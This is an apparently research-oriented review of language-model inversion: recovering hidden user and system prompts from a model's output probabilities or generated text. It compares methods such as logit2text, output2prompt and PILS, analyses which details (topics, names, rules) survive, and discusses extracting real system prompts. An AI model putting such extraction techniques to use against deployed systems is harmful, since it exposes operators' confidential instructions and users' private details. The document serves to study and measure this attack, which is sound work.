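Specifying a real prompt takes far fewer than 958 bits, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. Picking one of the 2.33 million prompts in Instructions-2M takes about 21 bits. An inverter can't pick from that list, since the test prompts are new to it, but the small number suggests how few of the possible sequences are plausible prompts.

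PILS gets far more data about each prompt than it could need to identify it. Nazir and colleagues stored more than 500 gigabytes for 2 million prompts, covering 16 steps each. That is about 2 million bits per prompt, or 2,000 times the limit for a 64-token prompt. The inverter trained on this data still missed more than half of the test prompts when it read 16 steps.

A lack of storage space therefore can't explain the losses, but these limits don't measure how much of the space holds information about the prompt. Much of the variety among answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 is due to chance. A hidden state has to help predict the next tokens, and many of its 65,500 bits may have little to do with the prompt's exact wording. Even information that is present may be in a form that an inverter can't use.

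### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure for observers with limited computing power. Its motivating example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain a lot of information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it.

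The definition starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is allowed to use. For prompt recovery, $\mathcal{V}$ could be everything that a T5-base inverter can compute with some setting of its weights. Let $X$ be the prompt and $O$ the target model's output. The remaining uncertainty about the prompt is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach:

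$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid O) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(X \mid O)\right]$$

The usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with a blank input $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(O \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid O)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best inverter has an average loss of 60 bits per prompt when its input is blank and it can use only the general patterns of prompts. If its loss falls to 35 bits when given the answer, the answer contains 25 bits of usable information about the prompt. Inverters are already trained to minimise this loss, so the loss on held-out prompts estimates the remaining uncertainty.

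If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. The inequality can fail when $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, because computation can make information usable. For example, decrypting a message doesn't increase the total information in it but makes it much easier to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information (2026)* makes the same point about vectors inside neural networks, which can contain a lot of information about something in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable.

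Inversion from text can do better than inversion from probabilities without violating the inequality, because the text may contain less information in total but more that T5 can use. When the target model writes an answer, it converts its hidden states into words, so the inverter has less left to decode. T5 was also pretrained on text.

In two experiments by Morris and colleagues, prompt recovery depended more on the size of the inverter than on the size of the target model. Increasing the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8 on distributions from the same small GPT-2. Increasing the target model from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, with the inverter kept at 60 million, changed BLEU by less than a point.

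### How training data can reverse the ranking

Xu and colleagues define usable information using the best method in $\mathcal{V}$, but researchers have to find a good method from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, and that their bound on this error is looser for more complex sets of methods. An input that is hard to interpret may therefore look much less informative when there is little training data.

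Two comparisons between a single distribution and a single answer fit this explanation. Morris and colleagues trained on over 2 million prompts and recovered 23.4% of test prompts exactly from the distribution and none from the answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* reports the opposite ranking for the same target model. The paper uses 15,000 training prompts from each of eight collections, all of which also contributed to Instructions-2M. Logit2text, which reads the distribution, recovered 0.05% of the test prompts exactly and had a BLEU of 21.5. Output2prompt, which reads one answer, recovered 4.0% and had a BLEU of 35.3. With 500 test prompts per collection, Logit2text recovered about 2 prompts exactly and Output2prompt about 160.

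In the later test, answers could be up to 256 tokens long, which may have helped output2prompt. Longer answers can't explain why logit2text fell from 23.4% to almost nothing, because logit2text doesn't use the answers. Some of the fall may come from the mix of prompts, since the test weighted all eight collections equally, while LaMini dominates Instructions-2M. But the most likely main cause is that logit2text needs much more training data.

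The later result also casts doubt on the text inverter from 2023, which recovered none of about 250 test prompts. If it had been able to recover 4% of prompts, it would almost certainly have recovered at least one. Either the shorter answers it was given contained much less information, or Morris and colleagues' training didn't make good use of them.

### What an even test would look like

An even test would change only what the inverter is allowed to see:

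1. Researchers choose one target model and one set of prompts, with a fixed split between training and testing.
2. They run the target model on each prompt once with greedy decoding and 64 times with sampling, and save every token along with the compressed distribution behind it.
3. They train the same inverter on different parts of these records, such as the greedy tokens alone, the tokens with their top-20 logprobs, the tokens with the full distributions, and the first distribution alone. Further runs use the sampled answers with and without probabilities.
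4. Every version gets the same number of training prompts and passes, and the same effort goes into tuning it. The researchers then repeat everything with different amounts of training data and with a larger inverter.
5. All versions reconstruct the same held-out prompts.

Each generation step could take one position in the inverter's encoder, with the token's word vector added to an adapter's vector for the probabilities. The text-only inverter would use the same design but leave the probabilities blank. This fits Xu and colleagues' definition, which requires that the observer can always ignore the extra input. If an inverter with text and probabilities did worse than one with text alone, its training must have failed, because it could have matched the text-only inverter by ignoring the probabilities.

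Repeating the test with different amounts of training data would show whether a gap between text and probabilities is likely to last. Existing results for single answers suggest that text allows better recovery with 30,000 training prompts, but the first next-token distribution allows better recovery with 2 million. If so, the ranking depends on the amount of training data.

Exact match alone would be a poor way to score this test, since it treats a missing comma and a completely wrong prompt as equal failures. Measuring usable information in bits would give partial credit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines (2026)* presents this common scale as the main strength of the framework. It also describes a version for individual cases, which can be negative when the model would have predicted better without its input. In prompt recovery, negative values would identify outputs that make the inverter's reconstruction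 worse, as a stray "(D)" in an answer might.

The most useful measure would be the conditional version of usable information in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which measures what one source of information adds for an observer who already has another. Here it would be the number of bits the probabilities add for an inverter that already has the text. This would separate what the probabilities contribute from what echo contributes, which the PILS experiments can't do.

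The test set should also be larger than usual. With exact-match rates around 25% and 1,000 prompts for each method, the standard error of a difference between two independent tests is about 1.9 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, it would be about 0.6. Using the same prompts for every version should reduce the error further.

### The closest existing experiments

A search found no published test that meets all these conditions on ordinary prompts. The PILS experiments come closest for probabilities alone, because one-step PILS and logit2text read the same distribution in different formats. On the chat model, one-step PILS leads the standard logit2text by 7.3 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, a rough indication of how much format and tuning can matter when the information is the same. Comparisons between different numbers of PILS steps are also fairly like for like, but none of the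 PILS inverters reads text alone.

Skapars and colleagues trained inverters on both next-token probabilities and generated text under similar conditions, using T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, and 400,000 random prompts for each. But an inverter can't use the patterns of ordinary language to recover random strings of tokens, so this comparison is a poor guide to ordinary prompts.

Their search algorithm gives a more detailed comparison. It had 1,000 iterations to find each prompt, and only the number of output tokens and the number of logits per token varied. The prompts were random sequences of one to three tokens, and the target was the 33-million-parameter story model. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

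| Logits seen per token | 1 output token | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 10 | 34.7 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

With 100 output tokens, a single logit for each token raised recovery from 16.7% to 69.0%. The top 10 logits over 25 tokens gave 90.8%, so in this setting recovery from short lists over many steps came fairly close to recovery from one full distribution. This suggests that an observer limited to top-k logprobs could still do well. However, this search needs the target model's weights, and trained inverters may not use short lists as well.

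In the last row, which uses all the logits, going from 1 output token to 100 lowered recovery from 99.9% to 94.1%, even though the longer output includes everything in the shorter one. The search looks for a prompt that matches every step at once, so the extra steps probably make the right prompt harder to find within 1,000 iterations.

The 52-point gain from one logit per token probably overstates what probabilities would add for ordinary prompts, because random prompts leave almost no trace in the generated text.

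## Which parts of a short prompt come back

Inverters usually recover a prompt's topic and the kind of task it sets, but they often lose names, dates and numbers. A reconstruction can therefore have a high token F1 and still lack the one word an observer wants, such as a surname. Most of the evidence on which parts are recovered comes from a few dozen printed examples, apart from one 2023 test of personal information.

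### Topic and type of task

Morris and colleagues print seven randomly chosen reconstructions by logit2text. Two are exact, and the other five stay close to the original subject. For example, a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship was reconstructed as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

An instruction can be recovered even when the text it applies to is not. One prompt contained the words "Published November" and an instruction to remove the spaces between words. Logit2text recovered the instruction word for word but turned "Published November" into "Displaying 1 to 12 of 12". Another prompt asked for the correctly punctuated version of "Meet Bessy Boot 1889". The request came back exactly, but the sentence became "Meet Betty in the 123".

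How an answer begins depends heavily on the task, so the task should strongly affect the next-token distribution. Position and familiarity could also explain these two results. Both instructions come at the end of the prompt, just before the token the target model is predicting, and both look like stock requests that could occur many times in the training data.

Sometimes the recovered prompt doesn't even contain the right task. Two test prompts used the same template, a request to classify a given name as male or female. With the name "frederiksen", logit2text returned a request to detect a person's gender from their name. With "Aung", it returned a request to calculate the average hexadecimal value of a string.

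Generated text also preserves the topic well. One prompt from Zhang and colleagues asked for a title for a news article about IBM's plan to buy a company called Venetica. Output2prompt recovered the request, both company names and the market they were competing in. It did not recover the day of the announcement or the location of IBM's headquarters, which would be unlikely to appear in a title.

Requirements about how to answer seem harder to recover. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* reports worse results on two collections whose prompts often add constraints on the answer's logic or format. An answer can satisfy such a constraint without mentioning it.

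### Sentence form and punctuation

A reconstruction can have the right form and most of the right words but a different meaning. One prompt was a question about what impact workplace policies have on reducing unconscious bias, and how to improve them. Logit2text returned a question about the impact of unconscious biases on workplace policies, and how to address them. The reconstruction reverses cause and effect, but its token F1 is still 65 if each word counts as one token.

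Morris and colleagues point out that all seven of their random examples correctly end with or without punctuation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five of the seven prompts are questions, and for those the inverter only had to detect a question. Of the other two, one ends in a list of options and the other in the stock phrase "No input".

Final punctuation should still be fairly easy to infer from next-token probabilities. The target model is likely to give "?" a high probability if a question doesn't yet have its question mark, and a much lower one if it does.

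Capital letters come back less reliably. Logit2text corrected "egyptian" to "Egyptian" in one prompt. But output2prompt recovered the ungrammatical app review "Nice Good apk" exactly, probably because some of the target model's answers quoted it.

### Answer options

Many prompts in Instructions-2M list possible answers. Four of Zhang and colleagues' examples show what output2prompt recovers of such lists from the answers of Llama 2 chat:

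| Question | Options in the prompt | Options in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the sun comes out? | People put on sunglasses; people take out umbrellas | Both |
| Where is the speaker from? | United States; United Kingdom; Canada; none of these | The three countries |
| Would you recommend this app? | Not at all; No; Maybe; Yes; Definitely | All except "Yes" |
| How should you clean a dirty pan? | Soak it; scrub it with a dry towel | Soaking, listed twice |

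The inverter recovered 10 of the 13 options. Of the other three, it left out two and replaced one with a copy of another option. It didn't add any options that weren't in the prompt.

The inverter probably recovers options when the target model's answers repeat them. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues don't print the answers to these four prompts. But the reconstruction of the question about the speaker contains the phrase "(drumroll please)", which isn't in the prompt and which the inverter almost certainly copied from an answer.

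The same inverter does invent options when it is given answers from Gemma 2B, a model it was not trained on. For a question about the most effective study method, which listed no options, it returned a multiple-choice question with five options, three of which were "cramming". For the question about the Japanese god of the sea, the options it returned included Poseidon and a sea serpent. BLEU was 31.0 on Gemma's answers, compared with 56.8 on those of Llama 2 chat. The inverter may have defaulted to a multiple-choice format from its training data when it couldn't decode the answers well.

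### Names, dates and numbers

Of these experiments, only the personal information test by Morris and colleagues scored different kinds of content separately. They took facts about people from Wikibio (Wikipedia biographies) and Synthbio (synthetic biographies), inserted them into templates based on prompts from Instructions-2M, and checked whether logit2text recovered each fact exactly.

| Kind of fact | Base, Synthbio (%) | Base, Wikibio (%) | Chat, Synthbio (%) | Chat, Wikibio (%) |
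|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Nationality | 64.5 | 34.2 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Month | 15.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Day | 9.0 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| First name | 5.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Last name | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Morris and colleagues add that the inverter typically fails to recover years too. The two Llama 2 models have similar results throughout. The largest relative gap between them is for months on Wikibio, but judging by the standard errors, each of those scores comes from only about 120 to 140 prompts.

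Some scores are too low because the scoring is very strict. Logit2text got no credit for "Egyptian" because the prompt said "egyptian", or for "February" because the prompt said "feb". In the published examples, names and nationalities are in lower case in Wikibio and capitalised in Synthbio. This difference may explain much of the 30-point gap between the two collections' scores on nationalities.

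The scoring can also be too generous. One prompt asked for the day of the week on "01. 01". Logit2text returned a request to convert the date 01/01/2018 to another format, and the scoring counted the day as correct because "01" appears in the returned date.

Exact scoring also hides partial recovery of names. Four of the seven personal names in the published examples came back as names that begin with the same letters. "Andrejs Kisins" became "André", "raoul" became "Ray", "Bessy" became "Betty" and "jack bruton" became "Jack". Similarly, "Qatari" became "Quakerism". A rare name usually takes several tokens, so the inverter may recover the first piece and complete it as a more familiar word. Seven names are too few to show how often this happens.

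One of the errors may come from the test itself. A shopping problem asked how much "Sally" would spend, and the template replaced her name with "Qahtani" in only one of two places. Logit2text returned a problem about Sally, which counts as a failure to recover "Qahtani" even though "Sally" was also in the prompt. It also returned the numbers 2 and 3, but changed three loaves at $2 each into two bags of candy and three bags of chips.

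### Why countries do better than months

The number of possible values can't explain the ranking. Identifying one of 12 months takes about 3.6 bits and identifying one of roughly 200 countries takes about 7.6, yet with the base model, logit2text recovers countries four to six times as often as months.

A more likely reason is how much the answer depends on each detail. One prompt was "State the capital city of Uzbekistan." The answer would be different for any other country, so the country should strongly affect the next-token distribution. Another prompt asked whether Jack Bruton was a bad driver because he had failed his driving test twice, and the answer would be the same if he had a different name.

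The two prompts about whether a name is male or female also fit this explanation. The target model needs only one bit of information from the name to answer, and logit2text recovered neither name.

The test therefore doesn't show whether recovery depends on the kind of fact or on its role in the prompt. To separate the two, researchers could use prompts where a country doesn't affect the answer, such as a shopping problem about someone from Uzbekistan, and prompts where a name does, such as a question about a famous person. If role matters more, recovery should fall for countries and rise for names.

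Training may also matter, because an inverter trained on few unusual surnames may not output one even when the distribution indicates it. Morris and colleagues note that Instructions-2M contains only a narrow range of personal information, and suggest more varied training data.

### How much the inverter guesses

An inverter can fill gaps with whatever usually appears in similar prompts. In the clearest example, the original prompt contained a statement that John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came out in 1937 and a question about whether he won the Nobel Prize that year. Logit2text returned a question about whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951.

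The inverter recovered the structure of the question but got the author, title, year and prize wrong. The wrong details still fit together, because Salinger's novel did come out in 1951. Morris and colleagues attribute this to T5's knowledge of Wikipedia. Once the inverter had chosen the wrong novel, the matching author and year became much more likely.

The same process can produce correct details. If logit2text had recovered "Of Mice and Men", it could have added Steinbeck's name and perhaps the year from T5's training. Both would have counted as recovered, even if neither came from the distribution.

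The length of the reconstructions is another sign of guessing. Logit2text matches the length of familiar prompts well, but its reconstructions of Anthropic HH prompts are on average more than twice as long as the originals. At that average, more than half of the reconstructed tokens have no counterpart in the original.

Output2prompt's success also depends heavily on how closely a prompt resembles its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Instructions-2M and tested it on ShareGPT and on Unnatural Instructions, a set of tasks written by an OpenAI model. They then trained it a little further on prompts from each test collection (50 according to their table, 100 according to their text). The last column gives the share of reconstructions that passed GPT-4o's similarity check.

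| Test prompts | Further training | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | No | 56.9 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| ShareGPT | No | 2.5 | 29.5 | 43.8 |
| ShareGPT | Yes | 7.5 | 42.9 | 39.5 |
| Unnatural Instructions | No | 4.4 | 36.0 | 63.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Yes | 29.5 | 65.8 | 81.0 |

Exact matches were close to zero on both unfamiliar collections, even after further training. But the reconstructions preserved meaning much better than wording. GPT-4o accepted 63% of the reconstructions of Unnatural Instructions made before further training, although their BLEU score was only 4.4.

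Further training of the inverter raised BLEU on Unnatural Instructions almost sevenfold, although it added no information to the target model's answers. This shows how much recovery depends on what the inverter has learned about likely prompts. The prompts in this collection tend to have a similar form, with openings such as "In this task, you are given", and the inverter may need only a few dozen examples to learn it.

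ShareGPT prompts are more varied, which may be why further training helped less. Length could also lower their scores. One of the ShareGPT prompts that Zhang and colleagues print has about 50 words and stops in the middle of a sentence. BLEU multiplies the score of a reconstruction that is too short by

$$e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

where $r$ is the length of the original and $c$ the length of the reconstruction. If an inverter writes 21 words, about the average for Instructions-2M, in place of 50, this factor is about 0.25. The reconstruction would then lose three quarters of its score even if every word in it were correct.

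Later results on ShareGPT suggest that the drop to 2.5 isn't typical. When Suhail and colleagues trained output2prompt on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M and tested it on ShareGPT, its BLEU was 34.3. They used a different target model, Qwen3-0.6B chat, and prompts of only 25 to 30 tokens.

Their own method, previous-token prediction, also depends on training with similar prompts. It scored a BLEU of 25.8 on ShareGPT after fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, but did much better after fine-tuning on just 400 ShareGPT prompts.

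Inverters without this training lose less accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* compares output2prompt with GPT-4o, which was given only four example outputs with their prompts. Across four target models, output2prompt's BLEU was 64% to 70% lower on Anthropic HH than on the eight familiar collections. GPT-4o's BLEU was at most 34% lower, and on one target model it didn't fall at all.

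In some of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the inverter reconstructs a prompt in a form it learned from a different kind of prompt. These examples seem to come from the version of output2prompt that they trained on system prompts, which all began with "GPT Description:". When given answers to a ShareGPT user's message about building a virtual-reality app, the inverter returned a "GPT Description" of an assistant called "HMD and Smartphone". It kept the headset, the tripod and the live video, which probably came from the target model's answers, but the form came from its training. After further training, it wrote a first-person message, but changed users "wearing the headset" to users who "are wet".

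### The missing control

The personal-information test doesn't show how many of the correct facts logit2text would have produced without the next-token probabilities. To find out, researchers could train a second inverter on the same prompts, with a blank input in place of the probabilities, and score it on the same facts. Any fact it recovered would have to be a guess based on what prompts usually contain.

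They could also give the original inverter the distribution from a different prompt. Its reconstructions would contain a normal variety of names and dates, and the score would measure how often these match by coincidence, including matches like the "01" in the wrong date.

Suppose an inverter recovers a share $A$ of some kind of fact with the correct output and a share $G$ without it. A simple correction for guessing is

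$$\frac{A - G}{1 - G}$$

This estimates the share of facts that the inverter recovers from the output, among those it wouldn't have guessed without it. Nobody knows the real values of $G$ for this test, but random guessing gives a rough estimate. For months, $G$ would be 8.3%, which would reduce the base model's score on Synthbio from 15.0% to 7.3%. For countries, $G$ would be about 0.5%, and the score would stay at about 87%. So guessing could account for about half of the recovered months but hardly any of the countries.

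These controls would still miss details that the inverter infers from other parts of the prompt it has recovered. A stricter control would give the inverter every word of the prompt except the fact being tested, once with the target model's output and once without. In the Steinbeck prompt, a language model could probably supply the author from the title alone. If the inverter did equally well without the output, recovering the author wouldn't show that the distribution contained information about his name.

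Two existing results partly fill the gap, though neither separates names from topics or dates. An inverter from Morris and colleagues that received only the highest probability had a BLEU below 5, so guessing alone seems to recover little of a whole prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* reports that GPT-2 gives the true prompt a lower probability when words in the answer are replaced or rearranged, so recovery must depend on the answer to some extent. But GPT-2 was already a very poor inverter, with a BLEU of 4.75.

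### Probabilities and text on the same facts

Morris and colleagues ran the personal-information test only on logit2text, not on their text inverter. Zhang and colleagues score output2prompt on whole prompts, so no result directly compares logit2text and output2prompt on names, dates or answer options. Suhail and colleagues also score whole prompts, as does *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* in its main results. Skapars and colleagues counted private tokens separately, but all six of their methods did poorly on those prompts.

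Names may well be easier to recover from generated text than from next-token probabilities. One of Suhail and colleagues' prompts was a request for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for the brand Semilac. The response mentioned "Semilac's values and products", and the inverter recovered the whole request, including the brand name, but then added an unnecessary second question. Logit2text has only the distribution for the first token of the response, so it can't copy a name that appears later.

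Recovery can fail even when the response repeats the prompt. Another of their prompts was about whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors that sell the same product and service. The response began by restating nearly all of this, but the reconstruction was about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Reconstructions from text also miss details that the response doesn't make obvious. The reconstruction of a request for a simple trading strategy "with code" didn't mention code.

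Morris and colleagues released their test prompts, so researchers could run output2prompt on the same facts. Names would be the most interesting case, because logit2text recovers them least often. A chat model asked whether Andrejs Kisins likes dogs, as in one of the prompts, may well repeat his full name, even though the name barely affects what the answer should be. Names would then be much easier to recover from the generated text than from the probabilities.

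## How much of a system prompt comes back

Inverters tend to recover a system prompt's purpose but lose much of its wording and many of its rules. PILS recovers about half of familiar user prompts word for word, but real system prompts are usually longer, and many of their rules affect only certain answers.

### Synthetic and real system prompts

Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they made one. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 apps from the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for custom versions of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained a version of output2prompt on 25,000 of these prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

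GPT-3.5 was also the target model. In response to four messages, it generated 16 short sentences describing itself, 16 questions it could answer, 16 situations where it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT, so the inverter had 64 short pieces of text about each app.

On the synthetic prompts, output2prompt scored a BLEU of 36.8, a token F1 of 73.8 and a cosine similarity of 98.1. On 29 real prompts from GPT Store apps, BLEU was only 6.4 and token F1 37.6, though cosine similarity was still 89.9.

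The synthetic prompts suit this method unusually well. They mostly describe what an app can do, which is also what the four messages ask about, while real prompts contain more commands. The synthetic prompts also all begin with "GPT Description:", and the same model wrote both the prompts and the answers.

One real prompt tells the model to act as an expert in front-end web development. Output2prompt recovered all four technologies the prompt names (Angular, TypeScript, JavaScript and RxJS) and the tasks of explaining and optimising code. It did not recover the rules to answer in the language of the question, never admit ignorance, and search the internet when a topic is unfamiliar.

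*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (AAAI 2026) also uses the synthetic prompts, but with Llama 2 chat as the target model and only eight answers per prompt. Its inverter scored a BLEU of 24.3 and a token F1 of 53.3, compared with 21.3 and 49.9 for output2prompt. It recovered 2 of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%), and output2prompt recovered none. Logit2text had a BLEU of 9.6, but it was trained on only 15,000 prompts, far fewer than it seems to need. Requests to repeat the prompt had an average BLEU of 3.3.

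GPT-4o rated 94.2% of the new inverter's reconstructions as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompts. The reconstructions still omit specific functions. For example, one prompt describes a companion for elderly people that can remind them of appointments and medications. Its reconstruction includes the friendly tone and the talk about old memories, but leaves out the reminders and adds conversations about current events.

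### Prompt length

To test the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for shorter and longer system prompts and ran the same inverter on them:

| Average length of prompt (tokens) | Average length of reconstruction | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 173 | 97.8 | 24.7 | 67.8 |
| 192 | 182 | 97.8 | 36.7 | 74.5 |
| 277 | 191 | 97.7 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| 433 | 204 | 97.4 | 14.0 | 61.8 |

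The longest prompts are four times as long as the shortest, but their reconstructions are only 31 tokens longer. A 204-token reconstruction of one of these 433-token prompts can contain at most 47% of the prompt's tokens. For the shortest prompts, the average reconstruction has 173 tokens, at least 65 of which must have been added.

BLEU's penalty for short output could account for the whole drop on long prompts. At the average lengths, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.95 for the 192-token prompts and by 0.33 for the 433-token prompts. Without it, BLEU would be about 39 and 43. These figures are rough, and a longer prompt offers more phrases to match, but they suggest that the inverter's output is about as accurate for long prompts as for shorter ones and only stops too early.

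The inverter probably misses half of the prompt because it was trained on prompts of about 200 tokens, with a limit of 256. The missing half may therefore be recoverable from the 64 answers. Training an inverter on longer prompts would test this.

The loss of detail barely affects cosine similarity, which falls by 0.4 points when more than half of the prompt is missing. One of the long prompts describes an adviser on SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. The reconstruction mentions "property wrappers" without naming the two in the prompt, and "other frameworks" without naming UIKit or AppKit. These omissions matter little in a general description, but a sentence missing from a real system prompt could be the rule about what the app must refuse to do.

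### PILS on system prompts

Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on the GPT Store prompts and on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of instructions that mostly assign the model a role. The inverter read 64 generation steps from Llama 2 chat. Its BLEU score was 7.7 on the Awesome prompts and 10.8 on the Store prompts, compared with 79.4 on familiar user prompts.

They then fine-tuned the inverter on 50 prompts from each collection, changing only the attention layers of T5's encoder. The table gives token F1 before and after fine-tuning. The output2prompt scores for GPT-3.5 come from Zhang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned on 50 prompts.

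| Inverter | Target model | Awesome, before | Awesome, after | Store, before | Store, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | GPT-3.5 | 28.8 | 47.9 | 37.6 | 36.3 |
| output2prompt | Llama 2 chat | 25.3 | – | 32.2 | – |
| PILS | Llama 2 chat | 38.3 | 50.7 | 34.1 | 43.7 |

With the same target model and no tuning, PILS scores 13 points higher than output2prompt on the Awesome prompts and 1.9 points higher on the Store prompts, though the second difference is well within the margin of error. After tuning, PILS scores higher on both collections, but the target models differ, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the probabilities.

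### Why real system prompts are harder to recover

Nazir and colleagues think the low scores are probably due to post-training that discourages models from revealing their system prompts. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't include a target model without such training. Post-training doesn't always make inversion harder, since Suhail and colleagues recovered user prompts more accurately from a chat model than from its base version.

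The results from GPT-3.5 also suggest that something else is involved, because BLEU fell from 36.8 on the synthetic prompts to 6.4 on the real ones even though the same post-trained model produced both sets of answers. The inverter that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-3.5's answers also worked on four other chat models without further training, with cosine similarities of at least 97. BLEU was 36.7 on Mixtral's answers, almost the same as on GPT-3.5's, but only 12.6 on Qwen1.5's. A model may have learned to refuse to repeat its instructions but still describe its job when asked.

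A direct way to test the effect of post-training would be to give a chat model the same text as a system prompt and, separately, as a user message, then ask the same questions each time. If much less of the text could be recovered when it was the system prompt, the likely cause would be special protection for system prompts.

Longer prompts are recovered less accurately. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* reports the same pattern for user prompts, where BLEU tends to fall as prompts get longer. But length probably doesn't explain the whole gap between synthetic and real prompts. Synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens still had a token F1 of 61.8, compared with 37.6 for real prompts. The real prompts would have to be much longer than 433 tokens for length alone to produce such a low score. That seems unlikely, since one of the published examples breaks off mid-sentence after roughly 200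 words, as if the researchers had cut it to a maximum length.

Tuning an inverter on 50 examples gives a partial measure of how much unfamiliar style hurts recovery, because only the inverter changes. On the Awesome prompts, output2prompt's token F1 rose by 19 points and its BLEU rose from 2.1 to 14.7. PILS gained 12 points of token F1 on the same collection and almost 10 on the Store prompts, although tuning may also have helped it adjust to longer prompts. Output2prompt didn't improve on the Store prompts, perhaps because 50 examples are too few for such a varied collection.

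Learning a collection's style can also introduce errors. One prompt in the Awesome collection begins "Need somebody with expertise on automobiles". Before tuning, output2prompt reconstructed it as a "GPT Description". After tuning, the reconstruction began with "I want you to act as", a common opening in the collection.

The remaining explanation is that real system prompts contain more instructions that don't affect the answers an observer sees. None of these experiments measures how common such instructions are. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* attributes weaker recovery to long prompts that combine requirements on role, tone and knowledge, but doesn't test these features separately.

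### Instructions that the output doesn't depend on

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented system prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". They point out that an observer who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the instruction to act as a historical analyst.

Let $a$ be the instructions in use, $r$ the unused rule, $u$ the user's message and $y$ the answer. Suppose the rule makes no difference to the answer when the message lacks the keyword:

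$$p(y \mid a, r, u) = p(y \mid a, u)$$

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

$$p(r \mid a, u, y) = p(r \mid a)$$

(assuming the observer chooses the message without knowing the rule). The answer then reveals nothing about the second role beyond what the historian role already suggests. Collecting 64 answers to the same message instead of one doesn't help, so the observer needs a different message.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much the message matters. To detect copied system prompts from a model's answers, the researchers compared answers under an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt from the same field. For each of eight sets of questions, they calculated how much of the variation in the answers' similarity depended on which prompt the model had.

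The average was 24.4%, excluding one set with faulty data, but a system prompt can leave a much stronger trace in some kinds of answer than in others. The figure was 42.9% for GSM8K, which contains maths problems where the model can explain its working in different ways, and 1.7% for MMLU, where most questions have a fixed answer.

Even on MMLU, choosing better questions raised Chen and colleagues' detection score from 0.878 to 0.980, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They selected the questions on which the original prompt and unrelated prompts produced the most different answers. They knew the original prompt, but someone trying to recover a hidden one has to guess which questions will bring out its rules.

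### Formatting rules, prohibitions and worked examples

The inversion results are scores for whole system prompts, so how well each kind of instruction survives is largely a matter of inference.

An observer should be able to recover a formatting rule when it changes the answers they collect. The four messages to GPT-3.5 probably keep such rules from showing, because they ask for numbered lists of 16 short items and so impose their own format. One real prompt, for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, requires a plan in pseudocode, then the code in a single block, with Markdown formatting. Output2prompt recovered none of these rules. They would hardly show in a list of short sentences about the assistant, but they probably would in the response to an ordinary request for a program.

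A rule in the system prompt might not be detectable from the model's answers. If a chat model already uses Markdown for code, its answers will look the same with or without an instruction to do so.

Rules about tone may be easier to detect, because they can affect every sentence. Chen and colleagues found that a one-sentence prefix about formal tone could reduce detection of a copied prompt from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with very short answers. The change in tone apparently altered the answers enough to make the rest of the prompt harder for their detector to recognize. An inverter might recover the instruction about tone from the altered answers, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

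Prohibitions are harder to recover because the only evidence is that a topic doesn't appear in the answers. If a model without the prohibition would mention the topic in 5% of its answers, 64 independent answers would all avoid it by chance only about 4% of the time. If it would mention the topic in just 0.1% of its answers, all 64 would avoid it 94% of the time, so its absence would be almost no evidence of a prohibition. Asking about the topic directly would be more informative, though a refusal could also come from the model's post-training.

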